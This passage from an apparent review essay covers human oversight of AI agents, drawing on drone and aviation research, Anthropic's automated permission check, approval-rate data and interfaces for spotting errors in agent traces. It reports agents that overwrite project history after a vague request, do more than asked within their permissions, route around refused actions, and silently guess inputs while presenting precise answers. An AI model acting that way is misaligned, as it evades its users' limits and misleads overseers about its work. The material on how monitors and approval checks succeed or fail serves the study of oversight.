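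The extra misses show that this is partly a stricter threshold, but the second stage also raises d′ from about 2.9 to 3.6. The estimate is rough because the test included only 52 real dangerous actions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check correctly identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" some proposed changes hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

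### The 70% threshold

An aid has to be right in about 70% of cases before it is better than nothing, according to a synthesis of 20 studies by Wickens and Dixon (2007). Rein, Masalonis and colleagues describe how the pair reached this figure in *Separation Management* (2012), a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration, though they count only 16 studies that met the criteria. Wickens and Dixon took 35 comparisons between people with and without an aid. They scored most of them 1 if people did significantly better with the aid, −1 if they did significantly worse and 0 if there was no significant difference. A line fitted to these scores crossed zero at 70% reliability, with a 95% confidence interval from 63% to 77%.

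Rein and colleagues repeated the analysis using the size of each effect, because statistical significance also depends on the size of the study. They also removed studies that lacked a proper comparison and added three others, which left 34 comparisons from 12 studies. Their fitted line showed no benefit from the aids at 65% reliability, but the confidence interval for that point ran from 39% to 72%. Reliability explained only about a quarter of the variation in how much the aids helped.

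The lower end of the scale also depends on very little evidence. Only two of the 12 studies found that people did worse with an aid, and both came from Dixon, Wickens and their colleagues, who used similar flight simulations. Without those two studies, there would be no crossing point to estimate. It is reasonable to conclude that a poor aid can be worse than none, but designers can't apply the 70% figure to every task.

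*Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* describes evidence that people often don't ignore a poor aid. They depend on an aid less as its reliability falls, but below about 75% they may keep depending on it even when they would do better without it. This dependence doesn't always last. In the two-hour drone mission, the Florida students agreed with their software less over time.

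Reliability is also misleading when faults are rare, because it includes all the sound actions that the detector correctly leaves unflagged. The detector in the example is right about 95% of the time, well above any proposed threshold, but 85% of its flags are wrong.

The measured reliability of an alerting system can depend on which correct non-alerts are counted. Rein and colleagues found this when they assessed Conflict Probe, software that warns air traffic controllers when aircraft may come too close. When they counted all the pairs of aircraft that the software had correctly not flagged, its reliability was above 72%, the top of their confidence interval. When they excluded those pairs, it fell below 39%, the bottom of the interval. They concluded that controllers would have to help decide which pairs were close enough to count.

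The share of alerts that were right also didn't predict how much an aid helped. In one visual search study, only 23% of an aid's alerts were right, yet people performed much better with it. They had no other task and could probably check each flagged place quickly. A supervisor can tolerate many false alarms if each takes a second to dismiss, but not if each requires reading 200 lines of code.

### Alerts that people hear or feel

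Sounds and vibrations can reach a supervisor whose eyes are busy. They can also carry more than a simple warning, for instance by growing stronger as a problem gets worse. Donmez, Graham and Cummings (2008) tested this with touch in a pilot study at MIT, *Assessing the Impact of Haptic Peripheral Displays for UAV Operators*. Thirteen people, mostly from the researchers' own laboratory, each supervised four simulated drones while listening for a word in radio chatter. A wristband vibrated when a drone drifted off course, and a vest inflated when a drone was going to reach a target late.

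Each person tried both continuous and threshold feedback. With continuous feedback, the wristband buzzed more strongly and more often as a drone drifted further, and the vest stayed inflated until the person dealt with the delay. With threshold feedback, the wristband buzzed once when the drift reached 10 degrees, and the vest inflated for two seconds.

People corrected course drift about 2.5 seconds faster with continuous feedback, and they responded to late arrivals about 1.7 seconds faster with threshold feedback. Donmez and colleagues suggest that continuous feedback suits gradual changes and threshold feedback suits single events.

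The result for drift is stronger than the result for late arrivals. For late arrivals, the researchers removed five responses that took longer than 34 seconds, four of them with threshold feedback. Including those responses would probably erase the advantage of threshold feedback. The researchers had some reason to remove them, because the vest seems to have malfunctioned in some cases and one person could hardly feel it. But a two-second signal is also easier to miss than one that lasts, and people who miss a signal are likely to respond late.

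The study can't show whether touch helped, because nobody worked without it. Participants missed only one problem in the whole experiment, so it provides little evidence about detection, as opposed to speed. Most participants preferred the threshold version of the wristband, and some thought the constant buzzing slowed them down, although they were faster with it. Some also relied on the wristband or vest to tell them when to look at the screen, which would have been dangerous if the device had failed.

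An earlier study by Graham and Cummings used sound to alert people to the same two problems, course drift and late arrivals. Continuous sound again helped with drift, but people responded slowest to late arrivals when these were signaled by a brief beep that competed with the continuous sound, probably because they hadn't heard the beep. Adding an alert to a channel can therefore make the others on it less useful.

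### Explaining a recommendation

Supervisors have more to do when they receive a recommendation than when they receive an alarm, because they have to judge a proposed action as well as notice a problem. An explanation might help them judge it. In an experiment by Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016), people directed several uncrewed vehicles using software that recommended a first and a second choice of plan for each mission. The software was wrong in three missions out of eight because of outside information, such as what the commander wanted. People made better decisions when the software showed more of its reasoning, and their workload and response times did not increase.

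An explanation could expose the kind of mistakes the software made in that experiment. If the software recommends a plan because it is fast, and the operator knows that the commander cares more about staying hidden, the operator can see the conflict from the stated reason. An explanation is less useful if the supervisor has no independent information to compare it with.

An explanation can also persuade someone to accept a bad action. Anthropic removes the agent's own messages before its automated check examines an action, so that they can't influence the check toward approval. When the company tried including both those messages and the results returned by the agent's tools, the check performed worse on the set of real dangerous actions. The test doesn't show how much of the decline came from the messages, and it involved software rather than human reviewers. But a person who reads "this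 is safe because you approved it earlier" could also be persuaded to approve a dangerous action.

Many approval requests give users too little information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* found that uninformative requests contributed to 31 of the 290 problems it examined. These requests showed the agent's proposed command but not what it would do to the user's files. For example, a script called setup.py could contain anything, even though a request to run it looks routine. To judge the request, the user needs to know which files will change and whether the change can be undone, but doesn't need an argument from the agent.

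### Consent and exception

Under management by consent, the system does nothing until a person approves, while under management by exception it goes ahead unless a person stops it. The difference is greatest when the supervisor isn't paying attention. If a supervisor overlooks a request to delete a database, an agent that needs consent will wait, but one that works by exception will delete it.

Waiting for an operator also causes delays. In Cummings and Mitchell's experiment, drones circled while they waited. But operators in the same experiment who could only veto attacks destroyed more friendly targets by mistake.

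*The Effect of Pilot and Air Traffic Control Experiences* (Reynolds, 2009) compared management by consent with management by exception in a drone simulator, using participants with backgrounds in piloting, air traffic control or human factors. It found no significant differences in performance, workload or situation awareness. This doesn't prove the methods are equally good, since a student's experiment can easily miss a moderate difference. Together, the drone studies suggest that management by exception is attractive when delay is harmful and an error can be undone, and management by consent when an error can't be undone.

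Requiring approval protects people only if they consider each request. Someone who clicks "approve" without reading is in effect using management by exception, where the agent acts unless a person objects, though the agent still has to wait for the click. With Anthropic's automated check, software decides whether to object instead.

This arrangement makes false alarms less harmful. When the check wrongly blocks a safe action, the agent receives the reason and usually finds another way, so the mistake doesn't lead people to ignore warnings. But a dangerous agent would also find another way. One user in *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several requests, saw the agent continue with a different approach, and couldn't tell whether it was still respecting the limit the user had tried to set.

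### What approval rates can show

Anthropic reports a 97% approval rate for Claude Code in its August 2026 announcement and a 93% rate in its account of how it built the automated check. Neither figure measures how carefully people read the requests.

Suppose 10 of 1,000 requests are dangerous. A perfect supervisor would reject only those 10 and approve 99%, which is more than real users approve. A careless supervisor who rejected 1 dangerous request and 29 harmless ones would approve 97%. People also reject requests for reasons other than danger, such as wanting the agent to try a different method.

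The figures cover only the requests that users still see. By June 2026, according to Anthropic, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without asking. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission checks off. A 97% approval rate would be more worrying if the remaining requests are the more unusual ones, and less worrying if the people who still receive requests are the more careful users.

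An experiment with planted dangers is much more informative. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company to do a coding task in an artificial environment. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced one permission request with text describing a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Only 143 (13.6%) rejected the command. The automated check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), including 800 that testers had approved. Testers rejected only six of the commands it allowed.

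Detection was also worse later in a session. Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so these figures compare different people, and those who reached 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start. The drop looks like a vigilance decrement, but habit could also explain it without any loss of attention, since nearly all the earlier requests had been safe.

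The 13.6% figure is a reason to worry about routine approval, but it is probably not a good estimate of how well people protect their own work, because the testers had no real project to lose. The published results for this experiment also leave out how many safe commands the testers and the automated check rejected, so d′ can't be calculated for either. In Anthropic's other test, however, the check blocked few ordinary actions. Anthropic makes the product and had a reason to show that the check was better than its users, but the gap between 13.6% and 89% is too large to dismiss for that reason.

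Evidence from real use also favors the automated check, but it is weaker. Among sessions flagged by Anthropic's safety systems, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. Users chose their own settings, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The comparison also relies on another AI model's grading of the harm. Anthropic still recommends that people review actions that could seriously affect live systems.

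Some designers hope to reduce the number of requests by predicting what a user would approve. *Let the Agent Do It?* points out that past approvals are a poor guide if many came from fatigue or a deadline. Software trained on such approvals would learn to approve nearly everything. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) instead asked people about imagined situations in which they were training a personal assistant. That avoids the pressure to get on with a task, but people may be more cautious in an imagined situation than they would want their assistant to be in practice.

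Users could also write the rules themselves. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) describes an experiment in which people without a software background wrote rules in ordinary language about the consequences they would accept. A rule could settle a later request or send it back to the user. The experiment compares this method with asking users to approve each action and with automated review. It counts both the harmful extra actions each method blocks and the necessary actions that still get done, because a method could prevent all harm by blocking everything. It also measures the number of requests and the time people spend on them.

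Even well-chosen permissions can't catch every fault. Several users in *Let the Agent Do It?* described agents that stayed inside the folder they were allowed to use but did more there than anyone had asked. An agent with permission to edit a report can rewrite its conclusions without triggering an approval request, and the supervisor will find out only by reading the report.

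## Interfaces tested for finding errors in AI agents' work

An agent that stays within its permissions can still produce a wrong answer that someone has to notice. Researchers have only recently begun to test which displays help people notice such errors. The most direct evidence comes from three studies at Microsoft Research, published by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues in February 2026. Each had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company, and eight people took part in both the first and second studies. All three studies used Magentic-UI, the prototype that shows a written trace beside the agent's browser.

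### Small errors in the ordinary trace

In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once, so they often had to leave one and come back to it. One task was the pizza order, which failed in only one of nine completed attempts, when the log listed three items but the cart held two. The other tasks went worse. Five of ten attempts to list every tuna appetizer on a recipe site produced a wrong list, usually because the agent hadn't scrolled down to a section whose heading was already on the screen.

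The third task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of daily tickets, if they went four times a year. The family had two adults and two children, aged 5 and 2. Ten of 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six cases, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Only three participants noticed the estimate, and none of them reached the right answer. An error of $5 in that price would change the cost of four visits by $20, but the final answer would look just as precise.

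The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, whose residents pay a different price. Two participants noticed, one because Magentic-UI raised the question and the other because they happened to be watching. On the Seattle Children's Museum website, the agent consistently assumed that the family lived in the state. It seems to have taken the easier path on each site, since the aquarium's site requires residents to tick a box and the museum's lists all its prices on one page.

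Many participants concentrated on the final answer, and some looked further only if it seemed unlikely, an approach that misses wrong but plausible totals. Participants also didn't always investigate the problems they noticed. One saw that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's official website, remarked that this defeated the point, and added, "I'm just gonna trust it."

Everyone in this study used the same display, so the results show that people miss errors in an ordinary trace, but they don't show whether another design would help people catch more.

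### A flowchart, a cited summary and a list of requirements

The second study tested three alternatives. A flowchart showed the agent's main actions in order. A cited summary briefly explained the answer, with underlined phrases that opened the relevant screenshots. The third design was a two-part list of requirements and assumptions. Requirements were conditions the answer had to meet, such as a train ticket being for a Friday, with a check beside each one the agent had met. Assumptions were choices the agent had made without being asked, such as leaving guests out of the price of a museum membership.

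Participants judged finished tasks, three with each design, and could always open the full trace. Two of the three answers were wrong.

| Design | Wrong answers caught | Right answers judged correctly | Average time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 9 of 23 (39%) | 11 of 12 | 391 seconds |
| Cited summary | 12 of 23 (52%) | 10 of 12 | 390 seconds |
| Requirements and assumptions | 15 of 23 (65%) | 12 of 12 | 525 seconds |

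People using the list did best at judging both correct and wrong answers, so they weren't just readier to report errors. But the tasks differed between designs, and each design had only two wrong answers, so one unusually hard task in the flowchart's set could account for most of the gap between 9 catches and 15. Participants could also answer that they had too little information, and the researchers decided task by task whether to count this as correct.

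The list also took the longest, although the times include thinking aloud. People turned to the full trace eight times with the list, four times with the flowchart and twice with the cited summary. Some complained that the list cut them off from what the agent had done. The list may have worked partly because people found it unsatisfying on its own and so looked at the evidence.

Another likely advantage of the list is that it could show what the agent had failed to find. One participant thought the other two designs conveyed "confidence in the result when there really wasn't any". Participants also praised the assumptions because they showed which other options had been possible. Even so, each of the three designs was at least one participant's favorite and another's least favorite.

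### A combined design that left accuracy almost unchanged

For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues put the requirements and assumptions on the same screen as the full trace. A green check mark meant the agent had met a requirement, a yellow question mark meant this was unknown, and a red X meant something contradicted it. Clicking an item scrolled to the matching text and screenshot and highlighted both.

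Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, four with this screen and four with the ordinary trace. Half the answers were wrong. The researchers balanced the tasks across the two displays, which removed the main weakness of the second study.

The advantage of the list largely disappeared. Accuracy was 77% with the list and 73% with the ordinary trace, and people caught no more wrong answers with the list. The estimated effect on accuracy was small (0.18 standard deviations), but the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.52 to 0.94, so a large benefit or a moderate harm is still possible.

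People took 41 seconds less to correctly reject an answer, a medium-sized effect (−0.65), but the interval ran from −1.54 to 0.12, so the result is also consistent with no effect. The change in confidence is more worrying.

| What the participant did | Confidence with the ordinary trace (1–7) | Confidence with the new screen (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a right answer | 5.1 | 4.7 |
| Accepted a wrong answer | 3.6 | 4.8 |
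| Rejected a wrong answer | 3.5 | 4.2 |

With the ordinary trace, people were clearly less confident when they accepted a wrong answer than when they accepted a right one, so a manager could have used low confidence to choose which accepted answers to recheck. With the new screen, that difference disappeared.

The evidence for this is thin because people accepted only 11 wrong answers with each display. The interval for the rise in confidence runs from 0.01 to 1.88, so it barely excludes zero. The calculation also treats the judgments as independent, although the same people made several of them.

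The experiment may have hidden a real difference in accuracy for two reasons. Participants could use the web freely, and many redid the task themselves, which would help them equally with either display. They also had only about five minutes per answer. But the researchers prepared the lists and highlights by hand. Software would make mistakes in writing them, so a working version might do worse.

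### Why sensible steps and green check marks can mislead

A flowchart of the aquarium task might show the agent opening the website, finding the ticket prices, finding the pass prices, multiplying by four and subtracting. Most people would take the same steps. But the agent guessed a price in one of them, and nobody can see that mistake by judging whether the steps make sense. In the second study, people who accepted a wrong answer often said that the process looked reasonable. One wrote that "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical". People gave the same reason for accepting right answers, and some caught errors by noticing a missing step. A sensible process is therefore some evidence that an answer is right, but the agent may still have used a wrong input.

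In the third study, a green check mark meant only that the agent's own trace reported a requirement as met. The researchers displayed the check mark even when the trace was wrong. Readers therefore saw the same claim twice, first in the trace and then in the list, and could easily mistake the check mark for independent confirmation. One participant said it made the system seem "100% confident".

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the check marks contributed to the misplaced confidence, but they didn't test the list without them. An experiment could compare their version with one that leaves the boxes empty for the supervisor to tick after looking at the evidence.

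A list also draws attention to what is on it. Participants tended to check parts that were easy to verify, such as the arithmetic, and missed errors elsewhere. Two became suspicious when the list contained few or no assumptions. This was sensible, since the AI monitors in AgentMonBench missed many of the hidden decisions they were supposed to find. Every participant thought at least once that the agent hadn't searched thoroughly enough. One pointed out that they could check individual facts but not whether the search was complete.

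### Looking things up in a trace

Other new interfaces have produced much larger improvements, but on an easier kind of task. *AgentGUI* (Zhao, Sohn and colleagues, 2026) presents a dashboard that draws each agent as a worker at a desk in a pixel-art office. Opening a desk shows the agent's timeline, activity feed, files and terminal commands.

Eight people each studied two recorded runs, one in AgentGUI and one in the agent's built-in dashboard. They answered 14 or 15 questions about each run, such as how the agent had divided its time or which files it had produced. With AgentGUI, they took an average of 90 seconds per question and got 93% right, compared with 145 seconds and 80% with the built-in dashboard. Both differences were statistically significant, although one score of 50% with the built-in dashboard accounts for part of the accuracy gap. Participants also reported less mental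 demand, effort and frustration with AgentGUI.

This experiment measured how quickly and accurately people can look up information, not whether they detect faults, because the questions specified what to find and the instructions specified where to look. AgentGUI should help a supervisor who wants to know how long the agent spent training a model, but it may not help one who doesn't suspect that the agent guessed a price.

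*From Watching to Steering* (Yan, Lei and colleagues, 2026) came closer to measuring error detection. It tested VibeTrace, which draws a coding agent's work as a branching diagram. Twenty people answered one multiple-choice question about each of ten recorded sessions, half of them with the diagram and half with the agent's ordinary log. They got 95% right with the diagram and 76% with the log, and took 44 seconds per question with the diagram instead of 100.

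Some of these questions asked people to locate an error or explain its cause. But the overall score combines them with questions about what the agent was doing, and asking people where an error is tells them there is one. It's also unclear whether the diagram would help with silent defects. VibeTrace marks failed steps in red, and one user followed three red marks to discover that an agent hadn't produced the web page he wanted because it had no permission to write files. When an agent guesses a price, no step fails, so there is no step to mark in red.

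*ExCritique* (2026) describes an interface for finding faults in AI-written explanations, which are much shorter than an agent's trace. In a controlled study with a short time limit, participants identified a larger number of problematic explanations with it than with a simpler tool. This outcome is more relevant than lookup speed, but the number can rise because participants report problems more readily as well as because they judge explanations better.

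An agent can also be hard to follow live. Several products show the agent's written plan on one side of the screen and its actions on the other. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), a study of how agents and their users respond to manipulative websites, eight participants said they switched back and forth between the two and often missed actions because the screen changed so fast. People watching drone video in Cooper and Goodrich's first informal study had a similar problem with their three windows.

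*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) summarizes a comparison of ways to oversee agents that operate a computer. The oversight method had more effect on how many problematic actions users encountered than on whether they managed to correct them. The choice of when people step in may therefore do more to prevent problematic actions than to help people correct them.

### Diagnosing a run that has already failed

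A developer who knows that an agent has failed still has to find out why. Epperson, Fourney and colleagues (2025) built AGDebugger to help with this, and describe it in *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems*. It shows the messages that a team of agents exchanged, and lets the developer return to any message, edit it and run the work again from there. A diagram shows the different versions.

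The study had two parts and 14 participants in total. In the first part, six people examined two failed runs, one with 71 messages and the other with 90. One of the agents' tasks was to find how many times the New York Yankee with the most walks in 1977 had batted that season. Participants received both the right answer and the agents' wrong one. They examined one run with all of AGDebugger's features and the other with a reduced version that had no diagram and no way to reset the conversation.

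The six participants' descriptions of the errors were "equally high-quality" with both versions, but five of them preferred the full version. They spent about 10 of their 15 minutes reading before trying any edits, which suggests that the editing features did little to shorten the reading, the hardest part of the job.

In the second part, eight other people received a list of the errors and had 30 minutes to steer the agents to the right answer. Only two succeeded. All eight edited at least one message, most often to make an instruction more specific. One person told the agent to sort the table of players by walks and read the first row, instead of asking for the player with the most walks. Participants gave the reset feature an average of 4.9 out of 5.

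The AGDebugger study measured diagnosis, steering, preference and usability. It did not measure detection, because participants knew from the start that the run had failed. It found no benefit for diagnosis, although six people are too few to rule one out. It had no comparison group for steering.

Resetting could still be useful once a supervisor suspects an error. In the aquarium task, someone who doubted the youth price could go back to that step, supply the real price and see whether the conclusion changed, without repeating the whole task.

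The Agent Trajectory Explorer, by Desmond, Lee and colleagues (2025), turns an agent's raw record into a form that developers can navigate and annotate. Its abstract reports no test with users, so the system is best treated as a design.

*OrchVis* (Zhou, 2025) proposes a display organized around goals. For a trip to San Francisco, the user would see separate goals for the flight, the hotel and the itinerary, with the agents' individual steps hidden. If the flight clashed with an evening show, the display would highlight both goals and suggest repairs. This could reveal a conflict that no single agent's log would show. Zhou leaves user studies to future work.

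OrchVis also calculates a satisfaction score for each goal by adding the share of essential conditions the agents have met to a weighted share of the optional conditions they have met. With a weight of 0.5, a plan that meets three of four essential conditions and every optional one scores 0.75 + 0.5 = 1.25, while a plan that meets every essential condition and no optional ones scores 1. OrchVis separately reports whether the goal has been achieved, and a supervisor would need to check that before the score.

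### Links to evidence

A display can link each claim to its source so people can check it. The best test of this used answers from a chatbot, not an agent's trace. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), 308 people answered difficult factual questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Each person saw eight AI answers, half of them wrong. The answers came with an explanation, three web links, both or neither.

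| What came with the AI's answer | People's accuracy when the AI was right | People's accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 67% | 22% |
| Explanation only | 78% | 17% |
| Links only | 73% | 32% |
| Both | 80% | 23% |

Links alone helped people reject wrong answers. An explanation without links made people more likely to accept an answer, whether it was right or wrong, and a process that looks reasonable can mislead people in the same way. When the AI was wrong, adding an explanation to the links removed most of the links' benefit.

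The choice of display also depends on how often the AI is right. When half the answers are wrong, as in this experiment, links alone give the highest overall accuracy, at about 53%. If the AI were right 90% of the time and people behaved the same way, overall accuracy would be higher with both links and an explanation (74%) than with links alone (69%), but people would catch fewer of the AI's errors. A company that chose its display by overall accuracy could therefore choose one that is worse for supervision.

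Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked a link. When the AI was wrong, people who clicked got 37% of the questions right, and those who had links but didn't click got 24%. People who click may be more careful anyway, so the links may not explain the whole difference. Some participants took the mere presence of links as a sign that an answer was credible, and links raised people's confidence even when the answer was wrong.

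Explanations did help in one situation, when the answer was wrong and its explanation contradicted itself. For example, one explanation gave population figures showing that Brazil has only about half of South America's people. Participants got 30% of these cases right, compared with 17% when the explanation was wrong but consistent. Each contradiction was within a single paragraph, so it was much easier to spot than one between two distant steps in a long trace.

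The links in this experiment led to real, relevant and generally accurate pages, but links in ordinary use are less dependable. *Verified Misguidance* (2026) examined 761,495 citations from ten AI models and found that 30.6% misrepresented the source. A supervisor who sees a link but doesn't open it may therefore become more confident in a claim that the source doesn't support.

### Critiques and arguments written by AI

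Another model can read the work and point out possible faults. In 2024, McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to write critiques of AI-written code. According to *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026), these critics caught more bugs than unaided people. On code with naturally occurring errors, the AI critiques were preferred to human ones in 63% of cases. The critics also reported bugs that didn't exist, but people working with a critic reported fewer of these than the critic did alone, which is a good reason to keep a person involved.

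Critics also have trouble finding omissions. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI systems. Individual systems caught between 30 and 71 errors. Together they caught 93, and in all seven that they missed, Litvak had deleted information from a paper. Using several critics might therefore help a supervisor find many of an agent's mistakes, but not a step that the agent left out of its report. Litvak didn't measure false alarms, which would probably also increase with more critics.

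AgentGUI includes an AI manager that checks an agent's work and returns it with comments. In one test, which involved no human supervisor, small AI models had to produce 15 files from a set of patient records. For one of these models, one audit by the manager raised the completion rate from 44% to 78%. The scoring only checked whether the files existed, so the test shows that the manager can catch missing files, but not whether it can catch errors in them.

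An accurate critique is useful only if it improves the supervisor's decision. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, tested two simple forms of help and found no overall advantage for either. In their first study, 192 people answered hard questions after talking to a version of GPT-4 that was known to be right 75% of the time. Half of them first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. Reading these arguments improved accuracy on questions the model got wrong, but not overall.

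Those results are compatible because the model was usually right. If arguments for both sides raised accuracy by six percentage points on the quarter of questions the model got wrong, a loss of two points on the other three-quarters would cancel the gain. Showing a supervisor both arguments might still be worthwhile if accepting a wrong answer does much more harm than questioning a right one.

In the second study, people researched the model's answers online, half of them with guidance from the model on how to check its claims. The guidance did not help overall. Both groups became more confident in the model's answers after their research, even when the answers were wrong.

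A full debate, in which AI systems argue for opposing answers, has had more encouraging results. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) tested human judges on questions that required expert knowledge about ten scientific and technological discoveries. The judges improved their answers after a debate, and those who began with low confidence benefited more. Debate may therefore be less useful for catching silent defects, since most people who miss one are already confident that the work is fine.

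### Making people stop and check

Software can also require the user to answer a question about the work before continuing, which researchers call a cognitive forcing function. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, tested this with 214 people who reviewed AI-written plans and drafts for five writing tasks. Three of the plans contained a planted error, which carried over into the draft. One plan had a wrong step, one was missing a step, and one included irrelevant steps.

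After participants gave a first opinion, one group had to identify assumptions behind at least one step of the plan. A second group had to choose the most important step and consider what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group did both exercises, and a fourth just clicked a button to proceed. Everyone then gave a final opinion and wrote feedback on the draft.

The group that looked for assumptions gave the most accurate feedback and accepted the fewest faulty drafts, but it did significantly better only than the group that did the what-if exercise. Neither exercise, nor the two together, differed significantly from the plain button on either measure. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the assumptions exercise "most effectively reduced overreliance", but the experiment didn't show that it was better than no exercise.

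In a further analysis that adjusted for differences among people and tasks, the assumptions exercise lowered the odds of accurate feedback by 55% compared with the plain button. The order of all four groups was exactly reversed, as was the difference between tasks, so people now appeared more accurate on faulty drafts than on sound ones. Accidentally swapping accurate and inaccurate feedback in the analysis would produce this pattern. The experiment is weak evidence in either direction, because the exercise helped if that swap happened but may have done harm if it didn't.

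Such an exercise might also fail because participants could choose which step to examine, so they could complete it on a sound step and never think about the faulty one. Software can force people to make an effort to check, but Dissanayake and colleagues found that people can make visible efforts without finding the fault.

Participants were again poor judges of how well the exercises worked. People who did both exercises gave them significantly higher ratings for helpfulness than people who did only one, but their feedback was not significantly more accurate than that of people who had just clicked the button.

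## Whether findings about drones apply to AI agents

Designers of screens for supervising AI agents have good reason to borrow from research on drones, because there is much more of it than research on supervising agents. The argument for borrowing has four steps.

1. People who supervise drones and people who supervise agents both look for uncommon faults on a screen that someone else designed.
2. The failures in drone studies result from this arrangement and not from anything special about flying.
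3. Supervising an agent involves the same arrangement.
4. Supervisors of agents should therefore fail in similar ways, and similar remedies should help them.

Many researchers think that overseeing AI raises problems already familiar from human factors research. In 2025, specialists in computing, psychology, philosophy and law met at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany to discuss human oversight of AI. One working group called the problems of overseeing a running system "old human factors wine in a new bottle", according to *Challenges of Human Oversight* (Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, 2025). *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework that grew out of the meeting, describes many of the issues as familiar but arguably more complex with AI.

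### Uncommon faults on someone else's screen

Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as a signal detection task in which the supervisor needs the right information, has to notice it and has to interpret it correctly. This describes both the remote pilot with the stuck throttle and the person who trusted the agent's log of a pizza order, so the first step is mostly sound.

But an agent's faults are sometimes common. In the aquarium task, most attempts gave a wrong answer. Someone who has learned to expect errors doesn't face the problem of rare signals, although that problem will grow as agents improve.

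Supervisors of agents can also make their own displays. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a report for the research institute Data & Society, describes a biology laboratory that tested agents on data about fruit flies. One task was to classify when a fly's leg was on the ground and when it was in the air. The lead researcher's first check was a simple plot of the positions of the left and right front legs over two seconds. A walking fly's front legs alternate, so if both lines rise and fall together, something has already gone wrong. A person reviewing an agent's analysis can ask for a new plot whenever they have a new doubt, whereas a remote pilot can't add an instrument during a flight.

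### Failures without an aircraft

Some of the failures in drone studies come from flying, such as the accidents with reversed joystick controls, but many others also occur in tasks without an aircraft. People who watched lists of internet addresses caught fewer matches in the last ten minutes, and students at a ship's simulated controls chose worse responses after an interruption. These results support the second step.

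*Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024) studied mammograms from 1,069,566 women in England. Two experts independently examined each woman's images on a screen. The share of cancers they caught didn't change as they examined 200 women's mammograms without a break of 20 minutes or more, even though screening found cancer in fewer than 1% of the women.

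The experts became more accurate overall. They recalled 4.66% of women for further tests at the start of a session and 3.24% by the 200th woman, because they raised fewer false alarms. Easier cases at the end of a session can't explain the drop, because in part of the study the two experts worked through the same batch in opposite orders, and recalls fell for both.

So a long watch for rare signals doesn't always produce a vigilance decrement. The experts set their own pace and chose their own breaks, which may have prevented a decline. Their training and the knowledge that a real patient could die may also have helped. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* answers such doubts with evidence that detection does decline in automated driving, surveillance and military monitoring. In automated driving, at least, the person watching doesn't set the pace. Control over pace could explain both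 sets of results, but nobody has established this by comparing such different jobs.

Taylor-Phillips and colleagues describe a less reassuring Norwegian study of 610,104 women. Over the first 100 cases in a session, false alarms fell by 19%, but the number of cancers detected also fell by about 5%. When people become less ready to report a problem, they may lose almost no real detections in one setting but some in another.

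### How supervising an agent differs

Much review of agents' work is more like reading mammograms than watching a radar screen. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that Claude Code typically worked for about 45 seconds before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted by the user. About one run in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes. After a short run, the user can examine the result at their own pace, so a vigilance decrement seems less likely than it is for someone watching a live camera feed.

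The volume of material reduces this advantage. Passi and Singh describe a team of five agents that had to find the westernmost and easternmost birthplaces of US presidents. The agents exchanged 90 messages containing 7,230 words, which would take about half an hour to read. Few people would spend that long on such a question. Watching live is harder, because the agents may change their plan before the supervisor has understood it. Gaube and colleagues think real-time oversight may be infeasible for systems of several interacting agents, and that such systems might also need restrictions that developers set in advance.

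An agent's mistake is often easier to repair than a drone's, but only if the supervisor notices it. The supervisor can usually run the agent again or restore an earlier version of a file, whereas a crashed drone is lost. In Anthropic's sample of nearly a million agent actions, only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Claude classified the actions, often without knowing what the wider system would do with the results. Even if the figure is right, about 80 of every 10,000 actions can't be undone.

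Pausing can cause trouble too. One Dagstuhl group considered a person who remotely oversees a fleet of driverless vehicles. The overseer doesn't watch continuously, because the vehicles make urgent decisions themselves and request help in other critical situations. The group wondered whether a vehicle always has a "safe state" to enter and whether the overseer can always put it there. The same question applies to an agent halfway through moving a database. Overseeing a fleet is much more like supervising agents than flying a drone by hand is, so research on such fleets may offer better lessons.

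Checking an agent's work also depends more on understanding than on perception. In another task at the fly laboratory, an agent had to compare how fast flies moved with a light on and with it off. It should have averaged each fly's speeds and then averaged across the group, but it used one fly to represent the group. That fly happened to be close to the group's average, so the answer fell within the accepted range. The result was "numerically right but methodologically wrong", and showing the number more prominently would not have helped anyone notice the error.

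A different error in the leg task could be even harder to see. Some programming languages number video frames from zero and others from one. If an agent moves data between them without correcting for this, it attaches every label to the wrong frame, but the code still runs and the plot still looks plausible.

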